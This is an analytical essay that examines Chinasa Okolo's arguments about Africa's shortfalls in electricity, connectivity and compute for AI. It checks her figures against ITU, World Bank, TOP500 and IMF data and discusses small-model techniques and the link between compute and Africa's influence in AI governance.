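# Chinasa T. Okolo on the compute and infrastructure divide facing African AI

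## 2023 and 2024: electricity, internet access and rented cloud services

Chinasa T. Okolo is a computer scientist who studies how African countries build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has argued that much of the continent lacks the electricity, internet connections, data centers and computing power that AI needs. She argues that this shortage holds back African researchers and companies and weakens African governments when countries negotiate rules for AI. She uses the term "AI divide" for the wider pattern of unequal access to the computing power, infrastructure, talent, money and decision-making behind AI.

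Okolo, a child of Nigerian immigrants, completed a PhD in computer science at Cornell University in 2023 and became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In the Brookings podcast interview *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa* (2024), she explained that she had wanted "freedom and independence". Many of the technology jobs open to her then centered on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and she did not want to work only on those. She has since left Brookings. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists her as the founder of Technecultura and an AI policy adviser at the United Nations.

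### What AI physically requires

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the model slightly after each batch. Each later use of the model requires more calculations. "Compute" means this processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Training a large model requires many GPUs at once, so their owners house them in data centers, buildings full of servers with the power, cooling and network links they need. A data center draws electricity day and night, and a power cut stops the work unless batteries or generators take over.

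Few researchers own such a building. Most use cloud services, which means renting computing and storage over the internet from a company that does own one. They avoid construction costs but still need electricity at their desks and a connection fast enough to move large files. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) describes how African researchers and firms have historically rented from data centers in Europe or the United States. This has caused delays, added charges for moving data, and created difficulties over which country controls the data once it has left.

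### The argument of November 2023

In *AI in the Global South*, Okolo (2023) wrote about developing countries in general and singled out Africa for its weak internet access. She writes that countries with poor infrastructure will struggle to develop AI systems because these systems consume large amounts of data and computing resources. She reports that internet use in Africa rose from 8% of the population in 2011 to only 36% in 2021. She attributes the low level of access largely to inadequate electricity and too little investment in fiber-optic cables, cellular towers and base stations (the radio equipment that links phones to a network).

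Okolo uses World Bank data on access to electricity. In urban Sub-Saharan Africa, 80.7% of people have electricity, compared with 99.9% in urban South Asia and 99.5% in urban Latin America and the Caribbean. In rural areas, the figures are 30.4% for Sub-Saharan Africa, 98.3% for South Asia and 96.5% for Latin America and the Caribbean. The comparison with South Asia is the most informative because that region is also poor and has a huge rural population.

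Okolo does not explain how low internet use holds back AI development, but it could do so in at least two ways. People who are offline produce little of the digital text and speech that developers use as training data. This is a serious problem for the African languages that groups she praises, such as Masakhane and Ghana NLP, are trying to bring into machine translation. Developers with poor connections also cannot make much use of rented data centers on other continents. National figures for internet use are a better guide to the supply of data than to working conditions in laboratories, because a country can have a few well-connected universities and a population that is mostly offline. Okolo lists several corporate laboratories that opened under those conditions, including IBM's in Nairobi (2013) and Google's in Accra (2018), and says that such laboratories need substantial infrastructure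 and skilled people to keep operating.

Okolo describes the stakes as economic, citing a PwC estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion, about 11%, would reach the Global South outside China. In 2023 she also asks that developing countries have seats on the bodies that discuss AI rules, but she treats this as separate from her infrastructure argument. She does not yet claim that a country without compute will have less influence once it has a seat.

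### Power, signal and the people still offline

Figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, allow a rough test of whether a lack of electricity and networks explains why so many Africans are offline. Like Okolo's electricity figures, they separate urban from rural areas. The table compares her figures for Sub-Saharan Africa with the 2024 figures in ITU's *State of digital development and trends in the Africa region* (2025).

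| Share of population | Towns | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of mobile broadband (3G or better) | 100% | 75% |
| Connected to electricity | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Using the internet | 57% | 23% |

Okolo's explanation accounts for much of the lack of internet use in rural areas, where a quarter of people live beyond any mobile broadband signal, about 70% have no electricity and 77% are offline. It explains less in towns, where everyone has a signal. Even if every townsperson without electricity is offline, they make up only 19 of the 43 people in every hundred who do not use the internet. The other 24 have both power and a signal. The electricity figures are older than the others, but if electrification has advanced since Okolo wrote, this unexplained group is even larger.

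Newer figures from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, point the same way. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) gives the main results of the association's November 2026 index: mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, and 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own. Only 8% live outside coverage. The other 64% could connect and do not, and GSMA blames the cost of devices, weak digital skills and a lack of relevant local content. (The 28% leaves out people who borrow a phone or go online only at a computer, so it should fall below ITU's figure for all internet use.)

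This qualifies Okolo's account but does not refute it. Limited network capacity also makes data expensive. According to ITU, an entry-level mobile plan in the region cost a median of 4.2% of income per head in 2024, more than twice the UN target of 2%, and a fixed connection cost 15%. Some of the people GSMA counts as covered but offline may be offline because there is too little capacity to bring prices down. Universities and data centers need fiber, so phone coverage is also the wrong measure for them. Only 30% of the region's population lived within 10 km of a fiber node in 2023.

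The electricity figures count connections, not hours of supply, so a household whose power fails every evening still counts as connected. For a data center, hours of supply matter most. Agbeyangi and Lukose call blackouts a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa, and even South Africa, which has more data centers than any other African country, has a history of scheduled power cuts. *Accelerating digital inclusion in Africa*, a viewpoint Brookings published in May 2025, describes electricity as the most pressing obstacle, ahead of the price of internet access and the shortage of skills. It cites an estimate that better transmission and distribution would cost $400 billion by 2050.

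### Why the internet figure is 36% again

ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use in Africa at 36%, against 74% for the world. Internet use in Africa grew over the previous four years, even though Okolo's figure for 2021 was also 36%.

Her number probably comes from an early ITU estimate. The Guardian Nigeria's *Internet users in Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, others up by 13%* reported ITU's finding that the online share of Africa's population grew by 13% in a year to 40% in 2022, which implies about 35% for 2021. The 40% appears in ITU's *Two-thirds of the world's population uses the Internet* (2022). ITU later gave 37% for 2023, 38% for 2024 and 36% for 2025. Each figure comes from a different edition, and ITU recalculates earlier years with each edition, so the lower figures don't necessarily show a decline.

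The reason is a shortage of household surveys, which are the best source on who uses the internet but are expensive. ITU received even partial household data from only nine countries in the region for 2022 to 2024. For the rest, its statisticians estimate internet use with models based on subscriptions, prices and national income, and they project the current year from past growth. ITU (2025) explains that the regional totals for past years can also change when a government sends in new data.

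Using only the 2025 edition of the data, *Moving the Needle on Universal and Meaningful Access* (de Vasconcelos Aguiar, 2025), written for the Internet Society Foundation, found that the share of Africans online rose from around 24% in 2019 to 35% in 2025. A straight line between those points would put 2021 at about 28%. By these later figures, Okolo's 36% was too high, growth continued after she wrote, and the gap was wider than she described.

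ITU has continued to revise its estimates. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of people worldwide and 32% of people in low-income countries are online, while the previous year's edition gave 23% for low-income countries. Annual growth of about 7%, the rate ITU reports for the least developed countries, would add roughly two percentage points to that 23%, so most of the increase probably comes from re-estimation. ITU's "Africa" region covers 44 economies and excludes ten countries, mostly in the north, including Egypt and Morocco. Agbeyangi and Lukose list those two at 82.7% and 92.2% online, so the rate for the whole continent must be higher than the regional figure.

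### The $100 billion estimate

Okolo makes a mistake about the cost of closing the gap. She writes that, by World Bank estimates, connecting the 100 million Africans in remote areas would cost at least $100 billion, which works out to at least $1,000 a person.

The World Bank's *Achieving Broadband Access for All in Africa* (2019) puts the cost of universal, affordable, good-quality internet access across the continent by 2030 at $100 billion. This meant bringing about 1.1 billion more people online, at roughly $90 each. The same release separately mentions 100 million people beyond the reach of ordinary mobile networks, who will need satellite or Wi-Fi links. Okolo seems to have combined the $100 billion with these 100 million people, which makes rural connection look about eleven times as expensive per person as the Bank's average. Remote villages surely do cost more to connect than that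 average, but the release gives no separate cost for them.

The estimate's breakdown supports Okolo's argument better than its total does. Nearly 80% of the money was for building and maintaining networks, where she says investment has fallen short. The World Bank's *Connecting Africa to Broadband* (2019) lists nearly 250,000 new 4G base stations and at least 250,000 km of fiber, plus $18 billion for digital skills and local content and $2.5 billion for regulatory reform. It also reports that an entry-level internet device cost a median of 40% of a month's income in 2018. Mobile broadband reached 70% of Africans when the Bank published the estimate and reaches 92% today, so operators have already done part of the work and the estimate is out of date. Agbeyangi and Lukose still give $100 billion as the additional broadband investment the continent needs over the coming decade.

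### Company cables and an independent cloud

Okolo cites 2Africa, a subsea cable led by Meta, as an example of progress on networks. It has 46 landing connections in 33 countries across Africa, Asia and Europe, and she describes it as the longest subsea cable ever designed. She welcomes the added capacity but distrusts large technology companies' ownership of such cables. Telecommunication companies own most of the world's estimated 485 working subsea cables, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft owned or co-owned around 30 in 2023 and had many more in development. She connects this with fears of "algorithmic colonization", in which the interests of large foreign companies override those of the communities affected by their systems.

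She gives no case of a cable owner doing this in Africa, so her point is about the leverage that ownership gives. The more immediate problem with the new cables is on land. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that bandwidth arriving at the coast rarely reaches inland communities because domestic long-distance links are expensive and fragmented. Governments could fund inland fiber regardless of who owns the offshore cables, and it would serve both households and laboratories.

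Her main remedy is for developing countries to invest in cloud infrastructure independent of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, with governments paying for data centers and training the staff to maintain them. She argues that an independent cloud can help manage high computing costs and keep data in compliance with local law. Brookings, which published the article, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

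The cost argument is the weaker of the two. Okolo compares no prices, and there is reason to expect a small public provider to be more expensive than a large American one. It would buy fewer chips, spread its staff over fewer customers and, in many countries, run generators during the power cuts she describes. A government might accept the higher price to gain control, or subsidize researchers so that they don't pay it, but neither would save money.

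In the same article, Okolo recommends partnerships with outside companies to speed up training, citing Nigeria's digital skills program with Microsoft as an example. She also warns that trained people may emigrate, which would hurt a public data center as much as a private laboratory. She adds that AI will not solve every problem and that spending on ordinary social services must continue.

### The July 2024 podcast

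In the Brookings interview, the host, Landry Signé, asked Okolo what she would expect in a framework for regulating AI. She wanted limits on uses such as warfare and policing, as well as clauses that oblige a country to build its own AI economy through science education, infrastructure, and money for startups and research labs. She said African developers have to rely on services like Google Cloud and AWS, which have many of their data centers outside the continent. This raises privacy problems, and it slows development because sending data to distant servers takes time.

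Both complaints are partly valid. Distance from the server is a problem for uploading large datasets over a weak connection and for services that must respond immediately. It matters much less for a training run that lasts for days after the data has been uploaded. On privacy, Okolo told Signé that 36 of 54 African countries already had data protection laws, which she considered quite robust, but that they lacked enforcement. A Nigerian regulator can reach a server in Lagos more easily than one in Ireland, but that helps only if the regulator enforces the law.

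The complaints of 2024 are also about where the servers are, while the remedy of 2023 was about who owns them. Local servers can still be foreign-owned. Microsoft opened a cloud region in Cape Town in 2019, and AWS has since set up there too, as Agbeyangi and Lukose note. A South African company that rents from either can keep its data in the country and avoid most of the delay, but it is still a customer of an American corporation. A Nigerian company that rents the same servers still stores its data in a foreign country. If speed is the aim, governments might do best to attract more American data centers, but this would not address Okolo's worry about dependence.

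Okolo wants infrastructure included in regulation because strategies are not binding. She observed that many African governments had published AI strategies with targets for 2030 or later, and that it was too early to tell whether these had had any effect. By her account, no African country had yet enacted a formal AI policy. ITU found that only 16% of the region's countries had a cloud computing strategy in 2023. A legal duty to invest would at least give parliaments and courts grounds to hold a ministry to account, but it would not supply the money, and in 2024 Okolo did not say where that should come from.

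## 2025: the Kigali summit and the case for smaller systems

At the first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali in April 2025, African governments named a sum they hoped to invest in AI. Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) held the summit with the World Economic Forum. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) reports more than 2,000 delegates and lists Okolo among the speakers.

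The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa’s savior*, writes that 49 of the African Union's 55 member states signed it, but the number is probably 52. AI Expo Africa's copy, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states, plus the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology on the continent. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) also gives a total of 54 signatories. The three member states not listed are Tanzania, the Sahrawi Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was in conflict with Rwanda. Okolo had the impression that this conflict also kept away European and North American development agencies, which are prominent funders of African AI.

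The signatories promise "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent. They also promise affordable high-performance computing for universities, research centers and startups, and regional data centers joined by a fast network. Sharing regional centers would spread the cost that Okolo's 2023 proposal for independent clouds placed on each government. But the declaration does not define "sovereign", so it is unclear whether a Microsoft-owned data center in Africa would count.

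### What became of the $60 billion

The declaration also announces a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, meant to combine public, private and philanthropic money, but it does not name contributors or set a deadline. Crystal Rugege, who runs C4IR Rwanda, spoke at the summit of "ambitions to raise" the money, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has paid into the fund or built anything with its money. In January, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) described the fund as existing largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions. In May, The New Times' *Rwanda to co-chair AI session at Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi* still called the $60 billion a pledge.

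Governments have made more progress in setting up committees. Smart Africa's board created an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Biometric Update's *Major AI DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* lists seven ministers and eight independent members, some of them from Google and Microsoft, whose hold on African infrastructure worries Okolo. The council first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports progress on policy coordination, capacity-building and partnerships but does not mention any money for the fund. On December 1, Smart Africa helped launch another group, the AI Leaders Collective, which aims to turn the continent's AI priorities into results,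 according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

Other institutions have started or proposed separate funds. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a $10 billion initiative in February 2026, and UNDP (2026) reported in October that the two were working to move it "from launch to delivery". Whitehead (2026) reports in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* that Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, has proposed another $10 billion fund.

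Strained public finances explain some of the delay. According to News Ghana, more than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, and the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short each year of what it needs to spend on infrastructure of all kinds. Okolo's caution in August 2025 looks justified so far. She warned that there was little information about what happened to the funding commitments in earlier AI declarations, and that this one would depend on whether governments followed through.

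### AI as "the only way"

Okolo's article mainly criticizes the mood at the summit. She objects to technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. Her main example is a report that organizers handed out at a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University. The report called AI "the Only Way" to change the region's most important sectors. Okolo replies that technology companies profit from such claims, since African governments are probably the continent's largest potential market for AI.

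A sponsor's commercial interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to check it. Better evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund's *Unlocking the Potential*, in which Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI would raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by about 0.2% over ten years under present conditions. With fast adoption and better infrastructure, the gain could reach 2.1%, and the economy could end up about 4% larger. They also report that 78% of the region's firms have regular power cuts, which cost an average of 8.4% of annual sales. Sales and national income are different measures, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that AI is the only way to transform the region. The paper also gives reasons not to dismiss AI. For example, farm advice services, some delivered by text message, have raised yields and incomes by more than 10%.

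Okolo also criticizes a speaker's plan to build a large language model for every African language. She calls this technically infeasible because many of the languages have too little digital text and the infrastructure is too weak. She thinks small language models may be more useful to people with phones and poor connections. A small model can work with less text than a large one, but it still needs some, so a smaller model does not solve the data problem for a language that people rarely write. Developers can also train one model on several related languages, so they do not need a separate model for each.

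### When a data center strengthens the grid

Okolo sees a possible benefit in the enthusiasm for AI. Countries that want to take part in AI research must invest heavily in electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing and education. She argues that this investment could also give citizens stable power, wider internet access and better schools, even after the AI bubble, as she calls it, shrinks. Her argument is easy to accept for schools and cables, because graduates can take other jobs and cables carry any kind of traffic. It is harder to accept for electricity, because data centers use power that many households lack.

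The usual answer is that a data center can pay for new supply. Few African customers can promise to buy large amounts of power for many years, so lenders hesitate to finance new plants. A data center can make that promise, becoming what energy specialists call an anchor customer, and the new plant and lines can then serve its neighbors too. The Energy for Growth Hub, a research group, made this case in early 2025 but warned that the wider benefit could disappear if data centers build plants only for their own use.

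Rose Mutiso made a similar argument for the same group a year earlier, but she is critical of talk of "leapfrogging", the idea that poor countries can skip a stage of development as many skipped landline telephones. In *Three Steps to Unlock the Potential of AI in Africa*, Mutiso (2024) argues that no country can skip the expensive work of building power plants and grids, and that optimism about leapfrogging leads governments to leave electricity out of their AI strategies. She still calls data centers "ideal anchor customers". Her view is compatible with Okolo's if governments put electricity first and do not expect it to follow from AI.

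If a 100-megawatt data center signs a long contract that allows a developer to build a 150-megawatt plant, other customers gain 50 megawatts. If the data center instead connects to a grid that is already short of power and nobody builds anything, other customers can lose up to 100 megawatts. Schindler and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on how governments and utilities write the contracts and whether they require extensions to the grid. Many governments also hold electricity prices below cost, so when a data center forces a utility to burn more expensive fuel, taxpayers may pay the difference.

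Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. Schindler and colleagues calculate that if the region hosted 0.5% of the world's AI data center capacity by 2035, it would need about 14 gigawatts more, roughly a tenth of its total generating capacity in 2023. Data centers already use 20% of Ireland's electricity, and some cities have halted new ones until 2028, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

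Even a good contract may do little for people with no electricity. Off-grid solar systems supplied 55% of new connections in Sub-Saharan Africa from 2020 to 2022, and these systems cannot run a large data center. A stronger grid helps the towns and firms already connected to it, but remote villages benefit only if someone pays to extend the lines.

A planned data center in Kenya was supposed to show that the anchor model works. Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, planned to spend $1 billion on it and run it on geothermal power. Schindler and colleagues describe it as if it were already operating, but *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that in May 2026 President William Ruto said the project was unlikely to go ahead and blamed a lack of power capacity. The data center needed that capacity to be in place before it could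 become an anchor customer.

In 2022 South Africa's government began a plan to end nationwide power cuts, and private companies have since built much more generating capacity. Akwagyiram credits the reforms with helping to end the scheduled cuts. Robert Skjødt, head of the data center company Raxio, wants other countries to let private generators sell directly to private buyers over the public grid. Kenya and Nigeria are making similar reforms. South Africa's reforms were meant for everyone and made the country more attractive for data centers, which is the reverse of the sequence Okolo hopes for. That order is also safer for a government, because households benefit even if no data center arrives.

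Okolo's claim that the benefits would survive the end of the AI boom also depends on who would repay the debt. A power plant would remain, but if the data center closed, the utility's other customers could be left with the loan for the plant unless the contract required the operator to keep paying. Kyle Volpi Hiebert of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, whom Akwagyiram quotes, worries more broadly that digital infrastructure could divert public money from more urgent needs. Okolo shares this concern and insists that governments pursue basic development whether or not it serves AI.

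### Edge computing, quantization and federated learning

Her other answer to weak infrastructure is to build AI that needs less of it. She recommends three techniques but does not explain them.

Edge computing means running a model on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone or a clinic's computer. A nurse could photograph a rash and get a suggested diagnosis without a mobile signal. But the nurse would still need a capable phone and a way to charge it, so Mutiso's warning about leapfrogging applies here too. Only about 55% of mobile connections in Sub-Saharan Africa were on smartphones in 2023, according to Schindler and colleagues.

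Quantization makes a model small enough for such devices by using fewer bits to store each of its parameters, the numbers that make up most of a language model. A computer normally has to hold these numbers in memory to run the model. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, more than most phones and many laptops can hold in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop and some phones, although the device needs extra memory for the text it is processing.

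Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16, so engineers who make this saving have to round each parameter much more coarsely. Rounding can make the model's answers worse, and a developer who tests it only in English may not notice a decline in its Hausa answers.

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays where it is. For example, a central server sends the current model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own patient records and returns the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes to improve the model, then repeats the process. Keeping the records at each hospital helps with privacy laws, although the parameter changes can sometimes reveal details of the records.

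Okolo writes that her three techniques avoid the heavy computing and connectivity demands of large AI systems. Federated learning does so only for small models. With the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each hospital would download 14 gigabytes and send back as much in every round, and training can take many rounds. Engineers can reduce these transfers by training only a small set of added parameters, but the hospitals would still need computers powerful enough for training, and whoever runs the central server would still control the finished model.

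None of the three techniques does much to reduce the cost of training the original model. Edge computing and quantization both start with a trained model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts the cost of training prominent models in the millions of dollars and cites a forecast that it will reach $1 billion by 2027. African developers can avoid that expense by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, but they then depend on a foreign company's decisions about which languages and data to include. They can also train a much smaller model themselves, but it will do less.

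InkubaLM, a compact language model from South Africa, is one example of a smaller system. It covers African languages including Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu, and Brookings says it focuses on particular language tasks and relies on edge computing for many of them. The article adds that small, purpose-built models can outperform large ones in local settings, but it gives no test results for InkubaLM. The languages it names each have millions of speakers, so InkubaLM provides little evidence about whether the approach would work for the many African languages with far less written text.

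### Whether the case depends on AI staying limited

A speaker in Kigali predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by the end of 2025. In a response published on August 1, 2025, Okolo wrote that AI systems were "quite far from being generally intelligent". Her assessment of what AI can do is now out of date. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Okolo also argued that a system should not count as generally intelligent unless it works well across languages and cultures, and success in mathematics does not show whether AI meets that standard.

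Okolo argues for small systems mainly because of power cuts, poor connections and high costs, which a better model in a distant data center does not change. Technical progress could more easily weaken her claim that a language model for every African language is infeasible, because better training methods could reduce the amount of text a model needs.

As large remote models improve, users give up more by relying on a weaker model on their phones. A typed question and its answer take only a few kilobytes, so even a slow connection is often enough to use a remote one. Small models have the clearest advantage where there is no signal, or where the law or a patient's privacy requires data to stay in the building.

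## January 2026: how scarce compute weakens Africa's voice in AI governance

In 2023 Okolo treated Africa's weak infrastructure and its weak position in AI diplomacy as separate problems. In January 2026 she and Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer and doctoral student at the University of Illinois, published a chapter that connects them, arguing that countries without the means to develop AI also lose influence over the rules for it. They write about the "Global Majority", by which they mean the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalization.

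### How few researchers have GPUs

Okolo and Raji describe the compute gap in broad terms, noting the high cost of training and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centers. Okolo (2026) gives more direct figures in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*. She writes that only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the compute they need, including about 1% who have GPUs on their own premises and about 4% who can pay for limited cloud access. The other 95% rely on shared or free tools such as Google Colab, which provides a GPU through a web browser.

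Okolo attributes these figures to the UN Development Programme, but they come from a guest post on the agency's website, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). Tsado and Lee analyzed how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi used compute. Lee founded Zindi, an online platform where data scientists compete to solve practical problems, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes investment in African GPUs.

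Zindi's members are not a representative sample of African AI researchers. Many are probably students or beginners with no budget for GPUs, and university labs with their own machines have less reason to join. The 95% also includes people who work on ordinary laptops, some of whom may need nothing more.

In another respect, the 5% figure overstates access. Most of those who pay for cloud services can afford only about $1,000 a month, which Tsado and Lee estimate buys two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. (Their prices are rough. Elsewhere in the post, $5,000 a month buys only five hours a day on the same chip, which raises the hourly price from about $17 to $33.) The post is good evidence that few Zindi members had regular use of a GPU in 2024, but it cannot establish what share of all African researchers have enough compute.

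Slow access to compute holds back research because developers improve models by trial and error. Tsado and Lee write that a developer in a G7 country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer may wait up to six days. At those extremes, the first could make 1,440 changes in a month and the second five.

More GPUs have reached Africa since Tsado and Lee wrote. Cassava, an African technology company, bought 12,000 from Nvidia for sites in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. iAfrica reports that Lee has welcomed a partnership that lets Zindi's members use Cassava's systems. But Tsado and Miller warn that new African data centers risk sitting empty without affordable GPUs, useful datasets, reliable power and enough demand.

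### Supercomputers and megawatts

Okolo also writes that 60% of the world's top supercomputers are in the United States (175), China (47) and Germany (41), and that Africa has none. Her counts add up to 263, which is 53% if she means the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 most powerful machines submitted by their owners. The TOP500 counts for June 2025 were slightly different (173, 46 and 43) and make 52%. The 60% appears in Tsado and Lee's 2024 post, so Okolo probably combined an older percentage with newer counts. By June 2026 the three countries' share had fallen to 47%, based on figures in the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

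TOP500's *Mohammed VI Polytechnic University* shows that Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer ranked 98th on the TOP500 list in November 2020 and was still on it in November 2025, at 383rd. The listing mentions only general-purpose processors and no GPUs, so Toubkal is poorly suited to training large AI models.

Cassava's new system in Cape Town is a more important exception. It entered the list at 36th in June 2026, nearly three months after Okolo's essay, and TOP500 lists it with Nvidia GPUs. It is about 25 times as fast as Toubkal but less than 4% as fast as the Chinese machine in first place. Only 27 systems were new to the November list, according to TOP500 (2026), so the Cape Town machine has almost certainly kept a high position.

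Data center capacity shows the whole gap better than a list of the largest machines. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, puts Africa's capacity at about 500 megawatts, or 1% of the world total. But The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026) also gives a world total of 122 gigawatts, which would make Africa's share only 0.4%. By these figures, Africa has about a third of a watt per person, compared with a world average of about 15 watts.

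Most of this capacity is used for banking, websites and other ordinary computing. Brookings puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of AI compute at 3%.

Obinna Isiadinso, who leads the IFC's investments in data centers, thinks Africa's best immediate opportunity is running trained models, which takes much less power than training them. Running them in Africa would make AI services faster and could keep more data on the continent. But it would not give African developers more influence over how companies design the models, the issue that concerns Okolo and Raji.

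### From compute to rules

Okolo and Raji treat scarce compute as a cause of weak governance. Other writers discuss both without saying that one causes the other. The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025), for example, calls compute the "defining chokepoint" in AI and lists governance as a separate policy area. Okolo and Raji do not set out their argument step by step, but it runs roughly as follows.

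Researchers with little compute produce less research and few models of their own, so people in their countries depend on foreign systems. Skilled workers and investors go where companies build those systems. The governments and companies there then have the expertise and money to write the rules for AI, which they can use to protect their lead.

Okolo and Raji show how unequal AI research is by noting that companies produced 55% of notable AI models, and that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, an earlier paper by Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), cited an analysis of two leading AI conferences in 2020 that had no African institution among its top 100 universities or top 100 companies.

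This evidence does not isolate the effect of compute. African universities also have less research money and fewer specialized teachers, and Okolo and Raji do not compare countries with similar education systems but different amounts of compute. They also acknowledge that many institutions outside the Global Majority cannot afford to train a prominent model. A lack of compute does not by itself exclude people from governance, since academics in Britain and the United States advise their governments on AI without being able to train such a model.

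Okolo and Raji cite studies that found AI systems underrepresent non-Western cultures and values. This supports their claim that foreign systems often fit local needs poorly. They go too far when they write that other countries "must use" these models, since developers can adapt open-weight ones.

They also cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and attribute such moves to higher salaries and better resources. More GPUs in Lagos would improve resources but would not raise salaries to Californian levels. However, they also cite research that names Lagos and Johannesburg among the world's emerging AI hubs.

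The last step of the argument, that expertise and money lead to control of the rules, has the least support. Okolo and Raji write that concentrated research has "cascading effects" on participation in governance, but they do not explain how those effects occur. Brookings calls countries in the Global South "rule-takers" and reports that fewer than 10% of AI governance frameworks originate there, though the region is home to 88% of the world's people. This figure confirms the imbalance without showing what causes it.

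Okolo and Raji could have tested the link between scarce compute and a weak voice in governance in their section on standards bodies, but they cover only three sets of broad principles. Civil society groups endorsed one in 2018, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted another in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the third in 2021. Technical standards are narrower documents that specify, for example, how to test a system for errors, and committees at bodies like the International Organization for Standardization write them. A count of who attends and leads those committees would be much better evidence.

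Okolo and Raji's leading example of rule-making power, the "Brussels Effect", also has little to do with compute. It is the tendency of European Union rules to spread to other countries. They spread largely because foreign companies want to sell to the EU's many wealthy consumers, and a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. Africa has more people than the EU but much less spending power, and its governments do not regulate as a bloc.

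Okolo and Raji's case is stronger for decisions that companies make without any treaty or law. A developer chooses its model's languages and training data and decides which requests the model refuses. Okolo and Raji write that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set "de facto standards" through such choices. A government has little leverage over these choices if it neither hosts the companies nor represents a large market. Compute matters directly here because a country that can train its own models can make different choices.

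### Rules that countries wrote without much compute

Okolo and Raji describe several cases that do not fit a simple link between compute and governance. One is the continental AI strategy that the African Union released in July 2024, which dozens of African experts helped shape. It covers the benefits of AI, local capabilities, risks, cooperation between government and industry, and international partnerships.

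The strategy is not a copy of European law. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The African Union groups risks by what they threaten:

- environmental risks, including electronic waste and data centers that strain water supplies;
- system-level risks, such as bias and the misuse of personal data;
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI;
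- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

African governments therefore did not need large data centers to set their own priorities, and the Africa Declaration of 2025 is a later example. But the strategy is not binding, and foreign companies can ignore it. The strategy is better evidence of Africans' ability to write policy than of their influence on the rest of the world.

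National AI legislation has run into a shortage of expertise rather than compute. Okolo and Raji criticize a Nigerian bill on the use of AI because it does not sort systems by level of risk and lacks technical specifications. Critics of a Kenyan bill say it has no effective means of enforcement. Governments need lawyers, engineers and regulators to fix these problems. Compute could help indirectly, since engineers who have built AI systems are better placed to write specifications for them, but a legislature can hire such people without having its own GPUs.

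The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a better test of international influence because it is a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the treaty, although none is a major source of compute. Okolo and Raji do not identify any clause these countries changed, so the case shows that the countries had access to the talks but not how much they influenced the treaty.

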